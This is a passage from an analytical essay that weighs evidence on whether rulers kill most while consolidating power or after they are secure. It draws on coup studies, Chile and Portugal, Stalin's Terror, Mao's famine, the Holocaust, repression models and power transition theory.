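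In a University of Chicago dissertation, Karas criticises an earlier version of van der Maat's classification for barely engaging with alternative explanations and for grouping very different events together. Indonesia and China, for example, differed in their economies, organisations and patterns of violence. Karas limits "consolidative" mass killing to Indonesia in 1965–66, Burundi in 1972, Ethiopia in 1977 and Rwanda in 1994. Karas puts Cambodia and China's Cultural Revolution in a separate "developmental" type, in which communist governments attacked rivals and informal networks that obstructed their control of the economy.

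The choice of cases matters when there are so few. Ethiopia is one of Karas's four cases, but van der Maat uses it as a comparison country without mass killing. Three of Karas's four began within two years of the leader's rise, if Mengistu Haile Mariam's rule in Ethiopia dates from February 1977, when he eliminated his main rivals. So the link with new leaders also appears in Karas's shorter list, but four cases are even weaker evidence than van der Maat's twelve.

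### The Rohingya in Myanmar

*The Puzzle of Genocidal Democratization* (Van der Maat and Holmes, 2021) applies the theory to Myanmar, whose army drove more than 800,000 members of the Rohingya Muslim minority from their homes in Rakhine state. The violence began in 2012, soon after the army started handing some power to civilians. There was no organised Rohingya insurgency at the time, and hostility to the Rohingya was long-standing, so neither explains why the violence began then.

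Myanmar's senior generals had retired in 2010 and 2011, leaving the army to Min Aung Hlaing, a relatively junior officer from its eastern faction. Van der Maat and Holmes argue that his most likely challengers came from the western faction, which had troops in Rakhine. A campaign there could weaken them by raising militias, tying down western troops about 650 kilometres by road from the capital, too far away to help with a coup, and placing those troops under new commanders. In August 2017, two elite divisions that answered directly to Min Aung Hlaing took control of the campaign. In 2018, he removed at least two generals who had held the western command, and in 2021 he seized power from the civilian government.

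Chris Wilson has offered another explanation for the same events, arguing that armies under pressure from democratisation may use atrocities to win popular support. Van der Maat and Holmes reply that the violence peaked in 2012 and 2017, not shortly before the elections of 2015 and 2020, and that the army's civilian opponents won both elections by a landslide. But an army can misjudge what voters want, and the worst violence came after its opponents had won in 2015.

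Van der Maat and Holmes admit that they have no "smoking gun" showing that rivalry motivated the campaign. They rate most of their predictions as inconclusive even when the evidence fits, because militias and changes of command are common in mass atrocities whatever their purpose. The timing is also ambiguous evidence for a theory about consolidating power. The first wave began about a year after Min Aung Hlaing took command, but the much larger one came more than six years after.

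The study also reports that armies carried out mass atrocities during counter-guerrilla campaigns in Guatemala, El Salvador, East Pakistan, Nigeria and Uganda at times of heightened military rivalry. This blurs the distinction that the 2020 tests drew between counter-guerrilla killing and other mass killing, because those tests found no significant relationship between rivalry and counter-guerrilla killing. If rivalry is common during both kinds of killing, its presence alone cannot show that a leader killed civilians to defeat a rival. Records showing that a leader chose where to send troops and militias because of whose followers were there would be stronger evidence.

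## Repression in the months after coups and revolutions

Mass killings of the kind van der Maat studied are so rare that reclassifying one or two cases can change the result. Coups are much more common and have exact dates, so researchers can compare how a state treated its people before and after each one. Repression tends to rise after coups that install a new dictatorship or overthrow a democracy, and to fall after coups that lead to democracy. The average change is small, though, and covers cases as different as Chile in 1973 and Portugal in 1974.

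### Twelve months before and after

Derpanopoulos, Frantz, Geddes and Wright (2016) counted civilians killed by governments and their supporters in the 12 months before and after 49 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1990 and 2014.

| Result of the attempt | Attempts | Change in recorded civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 | Median of zero, with several increases and one fall |
| New dictatorship | 7 | Median of zero, with some large increases |
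| New leader, same regime | 5 | Increase, mostly due to one case |
| Democracy | 7 | No deaths before or after |

Deaths fell after only one of the 49 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recorded killings could not fall if the government had none in the year before the coup. That was the case for all seven coups that led to democracy. The increases in deaths were not statistically significant.

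Guinea is one of the countries where a coup led to a new dictatorship. Captain Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, a day after the longtime dictator Lansana Conté died, and some citizens welcomed the change. The worst violence came nine months later, when security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest against the new government.

The same researchers also used a yearly index of repression from 1950 onward that covers torture, political imprisonment and disappearances as well as killings. They compared the year after each coup with the year before it. Repression rose after coups that created new dictatorships and fell after those that led to democracy, and both changes were larger after the Cold War. The changes after failed coups and coups that only replaced the leader were small and not statistically significant.

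This comparison leaves out the calendar year of the coup. For Chile, it would compare 1974 with 1972 and omit the last months of 1973, when the new government killed most of its victims.

### How large is the effect?

*Human Rights under Extreme Conditions* (Pfaff 2016) includes the year of the coup in its analysis. It uses the same index for 180 countries from 1950 to 2010, rescaled so that 0 means widespread abuse and higher scores mean more respect for people's physical safety. The model adjusts for each country's previous score, income, population and armed conflicts, among other things.

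| Event | Estimated change in score that year |
|---|---|
| Any successful coup | −0.4 |
| Any failed coup | −0.5 |
| Successful military coup against a democracy | −1.2 |
| Successful civilian coup against a democracy | −4.7 |
| Successful military coup against a military dictatorship | −0.7 |
| Successful military coup against a civilian dictatorship | −0.1 (not significant) |

The average effect of a successful coup is only about 2% of the scores' standard deviation of roughly 17 points. The largest estimate, for civilian coups against democracies, is based on only six successful coups. When soldiers overthrew a civilian dictatorship, scores were about 1.7 points higher three years later. Pfaff warns that estimates for later years can include the effects of a return to democracy.

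For successful coups in general, Pfaff found no significant further change in the index one to three years later. This is only weak evidence against a sharp peak followed by a decline, because an index that changes slowly and has one value per year can easily obscure a burst of killing that lasts a few months.

Respect for physical safety in Ghana deteriorated through a series of coups, the last of which brought Jerry Rawlings back to power in December 1981. It then slowly improved while Rawlings ruled as a dictator for more than a decade, before the country became democratic in 1993. This is consistent with repression falling as a ruler becomes more secure.

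### Failed and successful coups

A ruler who survives a coup attempt has a reason to hunt for plotters and may not know who they are. *Deterring threats and settling scores* (2020), by Curtice and Arnon, argues that this uncertainty prolongs the retaliation. In its data from 1980 to 2015, human rights worsened after both successful and failed coups, but for longer after the failed ones. In an earlier case, Macías Nguema suspended Equatorial Guinea's constitution and began a wave of repression after a failed coup in 1969.

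Other studies disagree about failed coups. Jean Lachapelle's 2020 article *No Easy Way Out* links successful coups, but not failed ones, to increased repression. Pfaff's estimates for successful and failed coups are too close to tell apart. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) suggests that the results are mixed because failed coups tend to push leaders further along a path they had already chosen. An average across these leaders would then combine some who were becoming more repressive with others who were liberalizing.

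If failed coups do increase repression, insecurity can make established rulers dangerous as well as new ones. A president who has governed for 15 years and barely survives a coup may react much as a new junta does.

### Who loses power and who is in the streets

Repression also depends on whom the coup removes. *Repression after Coups* (Aaskoven and Bjørnskov) studied coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 and found that repression increased more when the plotters overthrew a left-wing government. They argue that unions and similar organisations often support such governments and can bring many people into the streets. On this account, new rulers repress the people who could still mobilise against them, which fits the idea that violence during consolidation targets remaining threats.

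Mass protest can also have the opposite effect. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) examined coups and large nonviolent campaigns worldwide from 1950 to 2019. It measured changes in political institutions on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). In countries that were not democracies, a successful coup lowered the predicted score by about 1 point in the first year if there was no mass campaign, but raised it by about 1.7 points if there was one. Dahl and Gleditsch argue that repression is risky for a divided regime facing mass protest, because security forces ordered to shoot may turn against it.

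These findings are compatible if a crowd's effect depends on which side it supports. Protesters against the old ruler are potential allies of the officers who remove that ruler, while organised supporters of the overthrown government are potential enemies. Neither study tests this directly, and Dahl and Gleditsch measure institutions, which can become more democratic while killing continues.

Scholars also disagree about how often coups lead to democracy. Of the successful coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 1989, 14% led to democracy within two years, compared with 40% of those between 1990 and 2015. At least half in each period produced a new dictatorship. Derpanopoulos and colleagues found no reliable link between coups and democracy when they compared years with and without a recent coup within the same regime.

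Michael Miller replied that this method ignores short-lived regimes that began with a coup, because they have no years without a recent coup. Comparing years within the same country includes these regimes and does show a link after the Cold War. Derpanopoulos and colleagues accept this but point out that the difference depends on four cases, in Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and Niger. Miller's later work found that half of the democratic transitions that follow coups fail within ten years.

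### Chile after September 1973

On 11 September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected left-wing government of Salvador Allende. Chile later investigated the dictatorship's crimes in unusual detail, which makes it possible to follow the killing over time. As investigators confirmed more cases, the official number of people killed or disappeared rose from 2,298 in 1991 to 3,195 in 1996 and 3,216 in 2011, according to Universidad Diego Portales' *Cifras de victimas y sobrevivientes de violaciones masivas a los ddhh* (2011).

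| Period | Killed or disappeared | Approximate rate per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September to 31 December 1973 | 16 a day | 480 |
| 1974 to 1976 | 1 every two days | 15 |
| 1978 | 1 every 20 days | 1.5 |
| 1983 | 93 in the year | 8 |
| 1984 | 89 in the year | 7 |
| 1985 | 78 in the year | 6 |

At 16 a day, the first 112 days account for about 1,800 victims, or 56% of the official total for more than 16 years of dictatorship. Roughly 73% of the victims had died or disappeared by the end of 1976. A five-year cut-off would put the end of consolidation in September 1978, the year Pinochet expelled his main rival from the junta. The rate claim and the total claim therefore both hold for Chile, and they do not depend much on when consolidation ended.

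It is less clear that the junta killed because it was insecure. Armed resistance largely collapsed within days, and soldiers killed many of their victims after arresting them. In October 1973, an army delegation known as the Caravan of Death flew between provincial towns and had dozens of prisoners killed. These prisoners could not have overthrown the junta, but it may still have feared the parties and unions behind them, as Aaskoven and Bjørnskov's argument implies, or it may have wanted to frighten its own provincial commanders into obedience.

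The method of killing changed as the junta consolidated power. The Vicaría de la Solidaridad, the Catholic Church's human rights office in Santiago, recorded 1,000 cases of people who disappeared after arrest, 123 of which it was still investigating.

| Year of arrest | Disappeared | Share in Santiago |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 502 | 35% |
| 1974 | 265 | 82% |
| 1975 | 83 | 76% |
| 1976 | 116 | 95% |
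| Later years | 34 | not given here |

In 1973, soldiers and police arrested and shot people all over the country, and disappearances made up little more than a quarter of the total. In one region, the press generally announced the deaths, but most families never received a body. The army claimed that year that it had released six prisoners there, but they remained missing until 1990.

Between 1974 and 1976, disappearances made up most of the killings. A new secret police force, the DINA, worked mainly in Santiago and hunted members of particular organisations, first the Revolutionary Left Movement and later the Socialist and Communist parties. It usually denied holding them. This resembles the shift Kalyvas would expect as a ruler gains information, from broad violence to killing fewer, more carefully chosen people. The lower death toll therefore does not show that active opponents were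 safer. Death counts also omit the tens of thousands who survived torture and political imprisonment.

Killing increased again in 1983, when an economic crisis set off large protests. By then Pinochet had dominated the junta for five years, so the new danger came from the public. Even at its peak, the rate of killing in the 1980s was less than 2% of the rate in late 1973.

### Portugal after April 1974

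Seven months after the coup in Chile, a group of Portuguese officers called the Armed Forces Movement ended 48 years of authoritarian rule. The old regime's secret police killed four people when they fired on a crowd in Lisbon, but the new rulers did not carry out a campaign of killing. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, the officers initially wanted to end Portugal's colonial wars and reform relations between the army and the government, not to establish democracy.

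Portugal's new rulers had an insecure hold on power. Many people feared that officers close to the Communist Party would set up a Marxist dictatorship, and rival military factions attempted coups in March and November 1975. Large rallies against the communists strengthened moderate officers, and the country held free elections, even though these 19 months should have been very dangerous if insecurity leads to killing.

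Portugal likely differed from Chile in that few people were willing to defend the old regime. Crowds celebrated its fall, whereas the government overthrown by the Chilean junta still had the support of millions of voters and strong unions. The officers' aims also differed, and comparing two countries is not enough to tell which difference mattered most. The low death toll also covers only Portugal itself. As Portugal withdrew from its empire, a civil war began in Angola that was far deadlier than anything in Lisbon.

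### Revolutions that survive their first wars

Revolutionaries usually want to change much more than the government. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that this ambition explains why some revolutionary regimes last for decades.

1. The new rulers attack powerful groups such as landowners, churches and the old army.
2. These attacks provoke a civil war, an invasion or both.
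3. A regime that survives emerges with a united leadership and an army loyal to it. The fighting has also destroyed the institutions that rivals could have used to organise.

The Bolsheviks seized Petrograd in 1917 with few deaths, but the civil war that followed killed millions. Fidel Castro's rebels disbanded Cuba's old army in 1959 and executed hundreds of its members and other officials within months. They defeated an invasion by exiles in 1961, and Castro stayed in power until illness forced him to step aside in 2006.

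Sudduth and Bell found that changing a regime by force protects new rulers only temporarily. Levitsky and Way expect the protection to last much longer, because the violence removes rivals' organisations, which are hard to replace.

Early violence can also bring a revolutionary government down. Hungary's communist government of 1919 lasted 133 days before a Romanian invasion ended it, and the Khmer Rouge lasted less than four years. Looking only at long-lived regimes would lead us to overestimate what violence achieves. Movements that were already disciplined and well armed may have been better at killing their enemies and at staying in power, so the violence may not have caused all of the later stability.

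### Would the crisis have turned violent anyway?

Coups often happen during economic collapse, mass protest or war, any of which can lead to repression without a coup. Comparing a country with itself a year earlier controls for things that stay the same, such as its colonial history, but not for a worsening crisis. Koehler (2019) criticises earlier research for not separating coups during a crisis of the whole regime from other coups.

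Meyersson studies economic development by comparing successful coups with failed ones, since both tend to happen in troubled countries. This method works less well for repression, because a failed coup can itself cause a crackdown. Pfaff estimates that successful coups lower the score by 0.4 and failed ones by 0.5, which means that repression increased after both. Comparing the two groups would suggest only that success makes almost no difference.

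In Chile, the crisis alone is unlikely to explain the killings. The country had suffered strikes, street violence and a failed army revolt in the months before the coup, but nothing close to 16 political killings a day. The crisis may explain why the officers acted and whom they feared, but not why they killed so many people already in their custody.

Most of these studies have a more basic problem as tests of the rate claim. They compare a new ruler's first year with the previous ruler's last year, but the claim is about how the new ruler's first years compare with later ones. Suppose the old government killed 2 people a month, and the new one kills 10 a month in its first year and 100 a month in its tenth. A before-and-after study would correctly find that the coup led to more killing, but it would miss the later peak.

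Mass killing can come years after a takeover. Algeria's army cancelled an election and took control in January 1992, but the worst massacres of the civil war that followed came in 1997 and 1998, and most of them were attributed to Islamist insurgents. Iran's revolutionary government executed many of the shah's generals in 1979 and thousands of political prisoners in 1988.

Most coup leaders do not last long, which complicates studies of repression over longer periods. According to Dahl and Gleditsch, less than 70% are still in power the following year, fewer than half after two years, and fewer than a quarter after six. Any average for the sixth year therefore describes an unusual minority. Even among dictatorships that last, the pattern of violence varies. Sheena Greitens's 2016 work on secret police includes regimes whose violence declined after an initial wave, some where it stayed constant,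 and some where it grew.

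## Rulers who killed most after they were secure

Stalin, Mao and Hitler each oversaw far more deaths after they appeared secure than while they were consolidating power. Their cases are the strongest evidence against both the rate claim and the total claim, although scholars disagree about when Stalin's consolidation ended.

### Soviet death sentences by year

In 1953, Soviet officials counted the death sentences passed since 1921 in cases the political police had investigated. *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police* (Wheatcroft, 1999) reproduces their figures.

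| Year | Death sentences | Year | Death sentences | Year | Death sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 9,701 | 1932 | 2,728 | 1943 | 3,579 |
| 1922 | 1,962 | 1933 | 2,154 | 1944 | 3,029 |
| 1923 | 414 | 1934 | 2,056 | 1945 | 4,252 |
| 1924 | 2,550 | 1935 | 1,229 | 1946 | 2,896 |
| 1925 | 2,433 | 1936 | 1,118 | 1947 | 1,105 |
| 1926 | 990 | 1937 | 353,074 | 1948 | 0 |
| 1927 | 2,363 | 1938 | 328,618 | 1949 | 8 |
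| 1928 | 869 | 1939 | 2,552 | 1950 | 475 |
| 1929 | 2,109 | 1940 | 1,649 | 1951 | 1,609 |
| 1930 | 20,201 | 1941 | 8,011 | 1952 | 1,612 |
| 1931 | 10,651 | 1942 | 23,278 | 1953 | 198 |

The Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 accounts for 85% of the 799,473 deaths. Whether it fell within Stalin's consolidation of power depends on which marker of consolidation is used.

| Marker for the end of consolidation | Date | Share of death sentences since 1924 passed by the end of that phase |
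|---|---|---|
| Five years after Lenin's death | January 1929 | 1.2% |
| Stalin's last leading rival leaves the Politburo | December 1930 | 4.0% |
| End of the Great Terror | November 1938 | 93% |

The first two markers are not based on information about killing, and by both, almost all of the death sentences came after control was secure. The rate claim fails too, because death sentences averaged about 375 a month from 1924 to 1930 and about 28,400 a month in 1937 and 1938.

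The Soviet state had been able to arrest people on an enormous scale for years before 1937. *The scale of Soviet political terror* (Zhemkova) lists 505,256 arrests by the political police in 1933 and 936,750 in 1937. Arrests less than doubled between those years, while death sentences rose more than 160-fold.

The police figures are incomplete, but correcting them does not move the peak from 1937 and 1938. They omit, for example, the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn in 1940 and the mass shooting of Soviet soldiers accused of desertion in 1941. Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993), in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years*, also report 11,463 death sentences in 1933 for stealing public property, though the state probably spared many of these people. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people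 in 1937 and 1938, including deaths in custody and an allowance for missing records.

A more important limit is that the figures start in 1921, after most of the civil war in which the Bolsheviks fought to keep power, so they can show when Stalin killed the most people but not when the Bolsheviks did.

### Was the Great Terror part of Stalin's consolidation?

Some evidence suggests that Stalin was still removing people who could threaten him. The police arrested much of the party's Central Committee and the military high command, whose members had their own followers. Getty and colleagues found that people with secondary or higher education were nearly twice as common in the labour camps as in the general population, which suggested the Terror was aimed mainly at the elite.

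Another argument, defended by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, is that Stalin expected a war and wanted to kill anyone who might help an invader. Getty and colleagues note that the authorities suspected "fifth columns" of hidden enemies all over the country. In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) argue more broadly that a dictator may try to keep a regime in power by eliminating large numbers of citizens.

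A later version of their model helps explain why so many victims were harmless. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) argues that a dictator with poor information about real enemies will knowingly kill innocent people. Kikuta and colleagues' model has a similar implication for armed groups. But this reasoning applies to secure rulers too, because a ruler whom nobody can punish may expect almost no consequences for himself from killing innocent people.

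The choice of victims is harder to reconcile with a struggle for power. Rachinsky (2019), in *“The Lists” of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938*, studied lists of people whose sentences Stalin and his closest colleagues approved in advance. The first lists consisted largely of prominent opposition figures who had long been in prison or exile. Later lists included many senior officials and officers, but the lists for 1937 and 1938 contain only 43,634 names. Even if the state had shot everyone on the lists, these people would account for about 6% of the death sentences.

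Operations against Poles, Germans, Finns, Latvians and other national groups led to 247,157 death sentences, or 36% of the total, according to *human cost of communism part iv* (2005). Most of the remaining victims died in an operation against former kulaks (peasants the state had classed as rich), criminals and other supposed enemies. Getty and colleagues had no data on the ethnic origin of people who were shot, and warned that such data might change their picture of the Terror.

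Social control was another motive. A new constitution had just restored the rights of exiled peasants. *The Great Terror* reports that the police chief, Nikolai Yezhov, proposed sending those he considered anti-Soviet to camps, and that he wrote to Stalin in April 1937 to warn him about the scale of crime.

The best evidence that Stalin was still consolidating power during the Terror would be proof that some group could have removed him in 1936, perhaps because it had troops who would have obeyed it. Historians have had access to many Soviet archives since the early 1990s, and most believe that the police invented the military plot for which leading generals were executed. Stalin may still have feared a plot, but a ruler can be afraid and still have secure control, because secure control depends on what rivals could actually do.

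The order of events also counts against the consolidation view. The state shot Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other top commanders in June 1937. By the end of July, according to Rachinsky, Stalin and his colleagues had approved lists of about 3,700 people to be executed. The mass operations began in August, so the killing increased enormously after the officers best placed to lead a coup were dead. In November 1938, Stalin halted the mass operations by decree and replaced Yezhov without resistance.

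The threat of war is a more ambiguous explanation. Death sentences fell by 99% in 1939, the year war began in Europe, which seems strange if Stalin was killing people because he feared invasion. A defender of the fifth-column theory could reply that the police had already killed most of their suspects.

If "consolidation" covers anything a ruler does to become safer, it may last a lifetime, and the rate claim then means only that rulers kill while they rule. Anyone who dates the end of Stalin's consolidation to 1938 should be able to explain why defeating his rivals by 1930 was not enough. Fear of a German or Japanese invasion is not a sufficient explanation, because consolidation concerns threats at home.

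### Famine in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 probably killed between five and eight million people, several times as many as the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. Ellman estimates that there were about 10 million excess deaths from 1926 to 1939, and that repression in 1937 and 1938 caused at most 1.2 million of them.

Stalin had no strong rival in the leadership by the time of the famine. In 1932, Martemyan Ryutin, a former Moscow party official, circulated a document calling for Stalin's removal. The police arrested him, and nobody in the Politburo or the army acted on his appeal.

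Peasants had resisted more seriously when the state began forcing them onto collective farms. The police recorded more than 13,000 disturbances in 1930, so the rise in death sentences that year fits a struggle for control. The state exiled about two million people as kulaks in 1930 and 1931, according to Zhemkova's figures. The famine came after this resistance had weakened.

China's new communist government carried out mass executions while it was still insecure. It took power in October 1949 and began the Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries a year later, as it entered the Korean War. The defeated Nationalists still held Taiwan, and armed bands were active in parts of the mainland. Mao proposed killing about one person in a thousand. An internal report later put the number of executions at 712,000, though the historian Yang Kuisong thinks it may have been higher.

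The famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise farming, began almost a decade after the takeover. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. Even the low estimate, spread over three years, works out to about 417,000 deaths a month, compared with about 59,000 a month for the 712,000 executions if they had all taken place within a single year.

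A five-year cut-off would end Mao's consolidation in 1954. His control of appointments also suggests that he was secure during the famine. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in 1959, Mao dismissed him and the army accepted the decision. Van der Maat links some of the later violence under Mao to rivalry inside the party, but most of the famine's victims were villagers with no part in that rivalry.

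### Germany before and after August 1934

Hitler consolidated power in about 18 months. He became chancellor in January 1933, gained the power to make laws without parliament in March, and banned all other parties by July. At the end of June 1934, in the Night of the Long Knives, his forces murdered leaders of the Nazi Party's militia, the SA, and other opponents. Historians have identified about 90 victims. President Paul von Hindenburg died on 2 August, and the armed forces swore a personal oath to Hitler the same day.

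For a few years, Germany followed the pattern the rate claim predicts. The Nazis killed hundreds of people in 1933, many in improvised camps, but the number of camp prisoners had fallen below 4,000 by mid-1935. In 1938, Hitler removed the war minister and the head of the army without facing a revolt.

The systematic murder of Europe's Jews began in 1941, almost seven years after the oath, and killed about six million people. Even if 2,000 people died during Hitler's consolidation, the Holocaust killed more than a thousand times as many per month. The victims had no chance of removing Hitler. Most lived outside Germany and came within his reach through the army's conquests.

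A few officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, and the regime executed about 5,000 people in response. That was more than it had killed while consolidating power, but a tiny fraction of the number it killed in the Holocaust.

These three dictators are not typical, because unusually many people died under them. Francisco Franco's government in Spain executed tens of thousands of people in the years after its victory in 1939 and far fewer later, and Chile followed a similar pattern. Consolidation might therefore be the deadliest phase in most violent takeovers, even if most victims of dictators died under rulers who were already secure.

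### Repression as one ruler gathers power

In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used data on many dictatorships and a graded measure of personalism. They found that repression increases, and respect for human rights declines, as power becomes more concentrated in the ruler.

Personalism is one marker of the end of consolidation. If rulers killed mainly because they were insecure, repression should usually fall as they gained control of appointments and the security forces. The finding that repression increases with personalism suggests otherwise, but it concerns repression in general and does not show that mass killing becomes more common. A ruler can also dominate a regime and still be at risk from a popular uprising or a rebel army. Some of the association might also arise because repression can help a ruler gather power.

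Rulers can kill most after they are secure even if, as Sudduth found, purges cluster in the first years after a coup. If a ruler replaces independent generals with loyalists in the first five years and uses the loyalists against the public for the next 15, purges will peak early and repression late. Sudduth also found that violent purges were more common among former soldiers and rebels who ruled for more than ten years, which fits the same sequence.

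### Rummel's claim that power kills

The political scientist R. J. Rummel argued that governments kill more people the less anyone can restrain them. He used "democide" to mean murder by governments, including genocide and deaths caused by reckless disregard for life. On this view, secure control is dangerous because it removes the people who could restrain the ruler.

Rummel's totals are much less reliable than the general idea. In *Lethal Politics*, he estimated that the Soviet government killed 61,911,000 people between 1917 and 1987. His figure for 1936 to 1938 is 4,345,000, about four times Ellman's estimate for the two worst of those years. He combined published estimates, many from before the archives opened. In a 2004 study of Yugoslavia, Tomislav Dulić found that Rummel had greatly overstated the killing there too, partly because he relied on poor sources.

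The errors affect the timing of the deaths as well as the total. Rummel placed 15,613,000 deaths, a quarter of the Soviet total, between 1945 and 1953, when Stalin was most secure. Getty and colleagues report that the archives record 1,053,829 deaths in the main labour camps from 1934 to 1953. Rummel also counts other deaths, but his figures still make Stalin's last years look far deadlier than the archives do.

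Unchecked power is also not enough to cause mass killing. Sultan Qaboos of Oman held almost absolute power for decades after defeating a rebellion in the 1970s, and did not kill on a large scale. Alemán (2021), in *The Grim Reaper*, compared 121 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that communist dictatorships mainly restricted speech, travel and association, while military ones relied more on torture and extrajudicial killing. Yet Alemán notes that Stalin's Terror, Mao's Cultural Revolution and the Khmer Rouge's killings all happened under communist leaders who dominated both party and society. Rulers with complete control may therefore kill few people most of the time but, on rare occasions, kill enormous numbers.

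### When fear keeps the death toll low

People can be coerced even when a secure ruler kills few of them. If they expect punishment, they may not resist, and the ruler then has little need to use force. *Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) shows how this works in a model of a ruler facing a possible revolution.

1. The ruler has wealth A left after paying supporters, and spends r of it on force. Whoever wins a revolution takes what remains.
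2. People choose how much effort to put into a revolt. Each unit of effort counts l times as much as a unit of the ruler's spending.
3. A revolution destroys part of the wealth, leaving a share φ.
4. People do not revolt if r is at least lφA/(1 + lφ), because even a small effort would then cost them more than they could expect to gain.

If A = 100, l = 0.25 and φ = 0.8, the ruler can prevent a revolt by spending about 16.7.

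| Spending on force | Effort put into a revolt | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.0 | 49% |
| 10 | 13.7 | 25% |
| 15 | 3.9 | 6% |
| 17 | 0 | No revolt |

The ruler who spends 17 has the strongest forces and sees no fighting, so a researcher who counted only deaths would rank this ruler as the least repressive of the four.

Loyal security forces can have the same effect. Chin, Song and Wright (2022) argue in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that people are less likely to rise up when the security forces are personally loyal to the ruler, because they expect those forces to shoot. Nearly 60% of the dictatorships in their study never faced a major nonviolent campaign. In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov filled senior security posts with loyalists and members of his clan. The authorities broke up protests by a few hundred people in 1995 and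 later drove many dissidents into exile.

Chin and colleagues also expect loyal forces to respond more violently if an uprising occurs. Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad argue instead that governments already using preventive repression do not increase repression in response to protest, because people who protest anyway are hard to deter. Either way, deaths during protests are a poor measure of how much coercion people face in years without protests.

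Preventive repression means stopping opponents from organising before they become a threat, for example through surveillance, informers and early arrests. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2019) models a ruler who pays a security agency to do this work, but the agency can use its position to demand political influence or take bribes. In the model, the chance to take bribes makes agents put less effort into preventing threats, so the ruler is more likely to fall. AI surveillance might reduce rulers' dependence on people with interests of their own.

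### Struggle, ideology and uncorrected policy

Deaths under a dictatorship can have different causes, and only some should become rarer as the ruler becomes secure.

| Source of deaths | Typical victims | When the danger should be greatest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggle for power | Rivals and their supporters | Before secure control | Night of the Long Knives |
| Ideological project | Groups that the ideology condemns | Once the ruler has the means to attack them | The Holocaust |
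| Policy that nobody could correct | Anyone the policy harms, often the rural poor | After critics have lost their influence | The Great Leap famine |

A commitment problem can help explain deaths from a struggle for power, but not the murder of people who were never a threat. A secure ruler can carry out an ideological project more easily because fewer people can obstruct it.

The Great Leap famine shows how a policy can become deadlier when nobody can safely criticise it. Local officials exaggerated harvests because their superiors punished bad news. In 1958, the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was probably about 200 million. The state then took too much grain from villages with little to spare. After Peng Dehuai lost his post for criticising the policy, other officials had even more reason to keep quiet. The leadership began to retreat from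 the policy in late 1960, after millions had died.

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that democracies with a free press avoid famines because their governments have to respond to public criticism. Blattman and colleagues found a similar but milder problem in economic growth, which was slower in personalist dictatorships but not in dictatorships with stronger institutions. They attribute the slower growth partly to poor public services and conflict.

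Some deaths have more than one cause. Soviet collectivisation was an ideological project that began with a real struggle against peasants and ended in a famine. The historian Robert Conquest argued that Stalin inflicted the famine deliberately, while Wheatcroft defends scholars who found evidence that Stalin did not plan it. Many of the deaths belong with ideological killing or the struggle against the peasants if Conquest is right, but more of them resulted from a disastrous policy that nobody could make Stalin change if Wheatcroft is.

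## Attacks by outside powers before a rival's lead becomes permanent

Foreign armies can overthrow a ruler who has no rivals left at home. They overthrew Hitler and Pol Pot after both men had attacked neighbouring countries. But a government may also attack a state that has done it no harm, because it expects that state to become too strong to resist. Some writers fear that AI will create this situation between the United States and China. If one country were about to gain a permanent lead, its rivals would have one last chance to stop it, much as a new ruler's rivals do while he is consolidating power.

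### Rising and declining states

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. In this theory, a dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself, and war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the order catches up with the dominant state or overtakes it. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on pairs of the strongest states over about a century, using economic output to measure power.

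| Relative power of the two states | Periods without a major war | Periods with one |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking | 5 | 5 |

If war were equally likely in all 20 periods, the chance of all five wars falling in the last row would be about 1 in 62. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because some of the pairs fought each other in the same world war. Half of the overtakings happened without a major war. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, and supporters of the theory say this was because it broadly accepted the order Britain had built.

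Power transition theory usually predicts that the rising state will start the war. Theories of preventive war predict that the declining state will, because it would rather fight now than from a weaker position later, as in Powell's condition for a fight. Jack Levy (1987) distinguishes this motive from pre-emption, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent, and notes that a declining state has other options, such as finding allies or making concessions. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. In 1914, for example, German generals expected Russia's rearmament to put victory out of reach by about 1917. Historians still disagree about how far that fear explains Germany's decisions.

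The best-known figure comes from Graham Allison, who counted 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. The 75% rate depends heavily on what counts as a case. Joseph Nye asked whether Britain and Germany should count as one case or two, since Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in 1871 and fought Germany only in 1914. Allison also includes Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, although Japan's economy was far smaller than America's and was not about to overtake it. Neither of the two cases since the invention of nuclear weapons led to war.

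### Strikes on nuclear programmes

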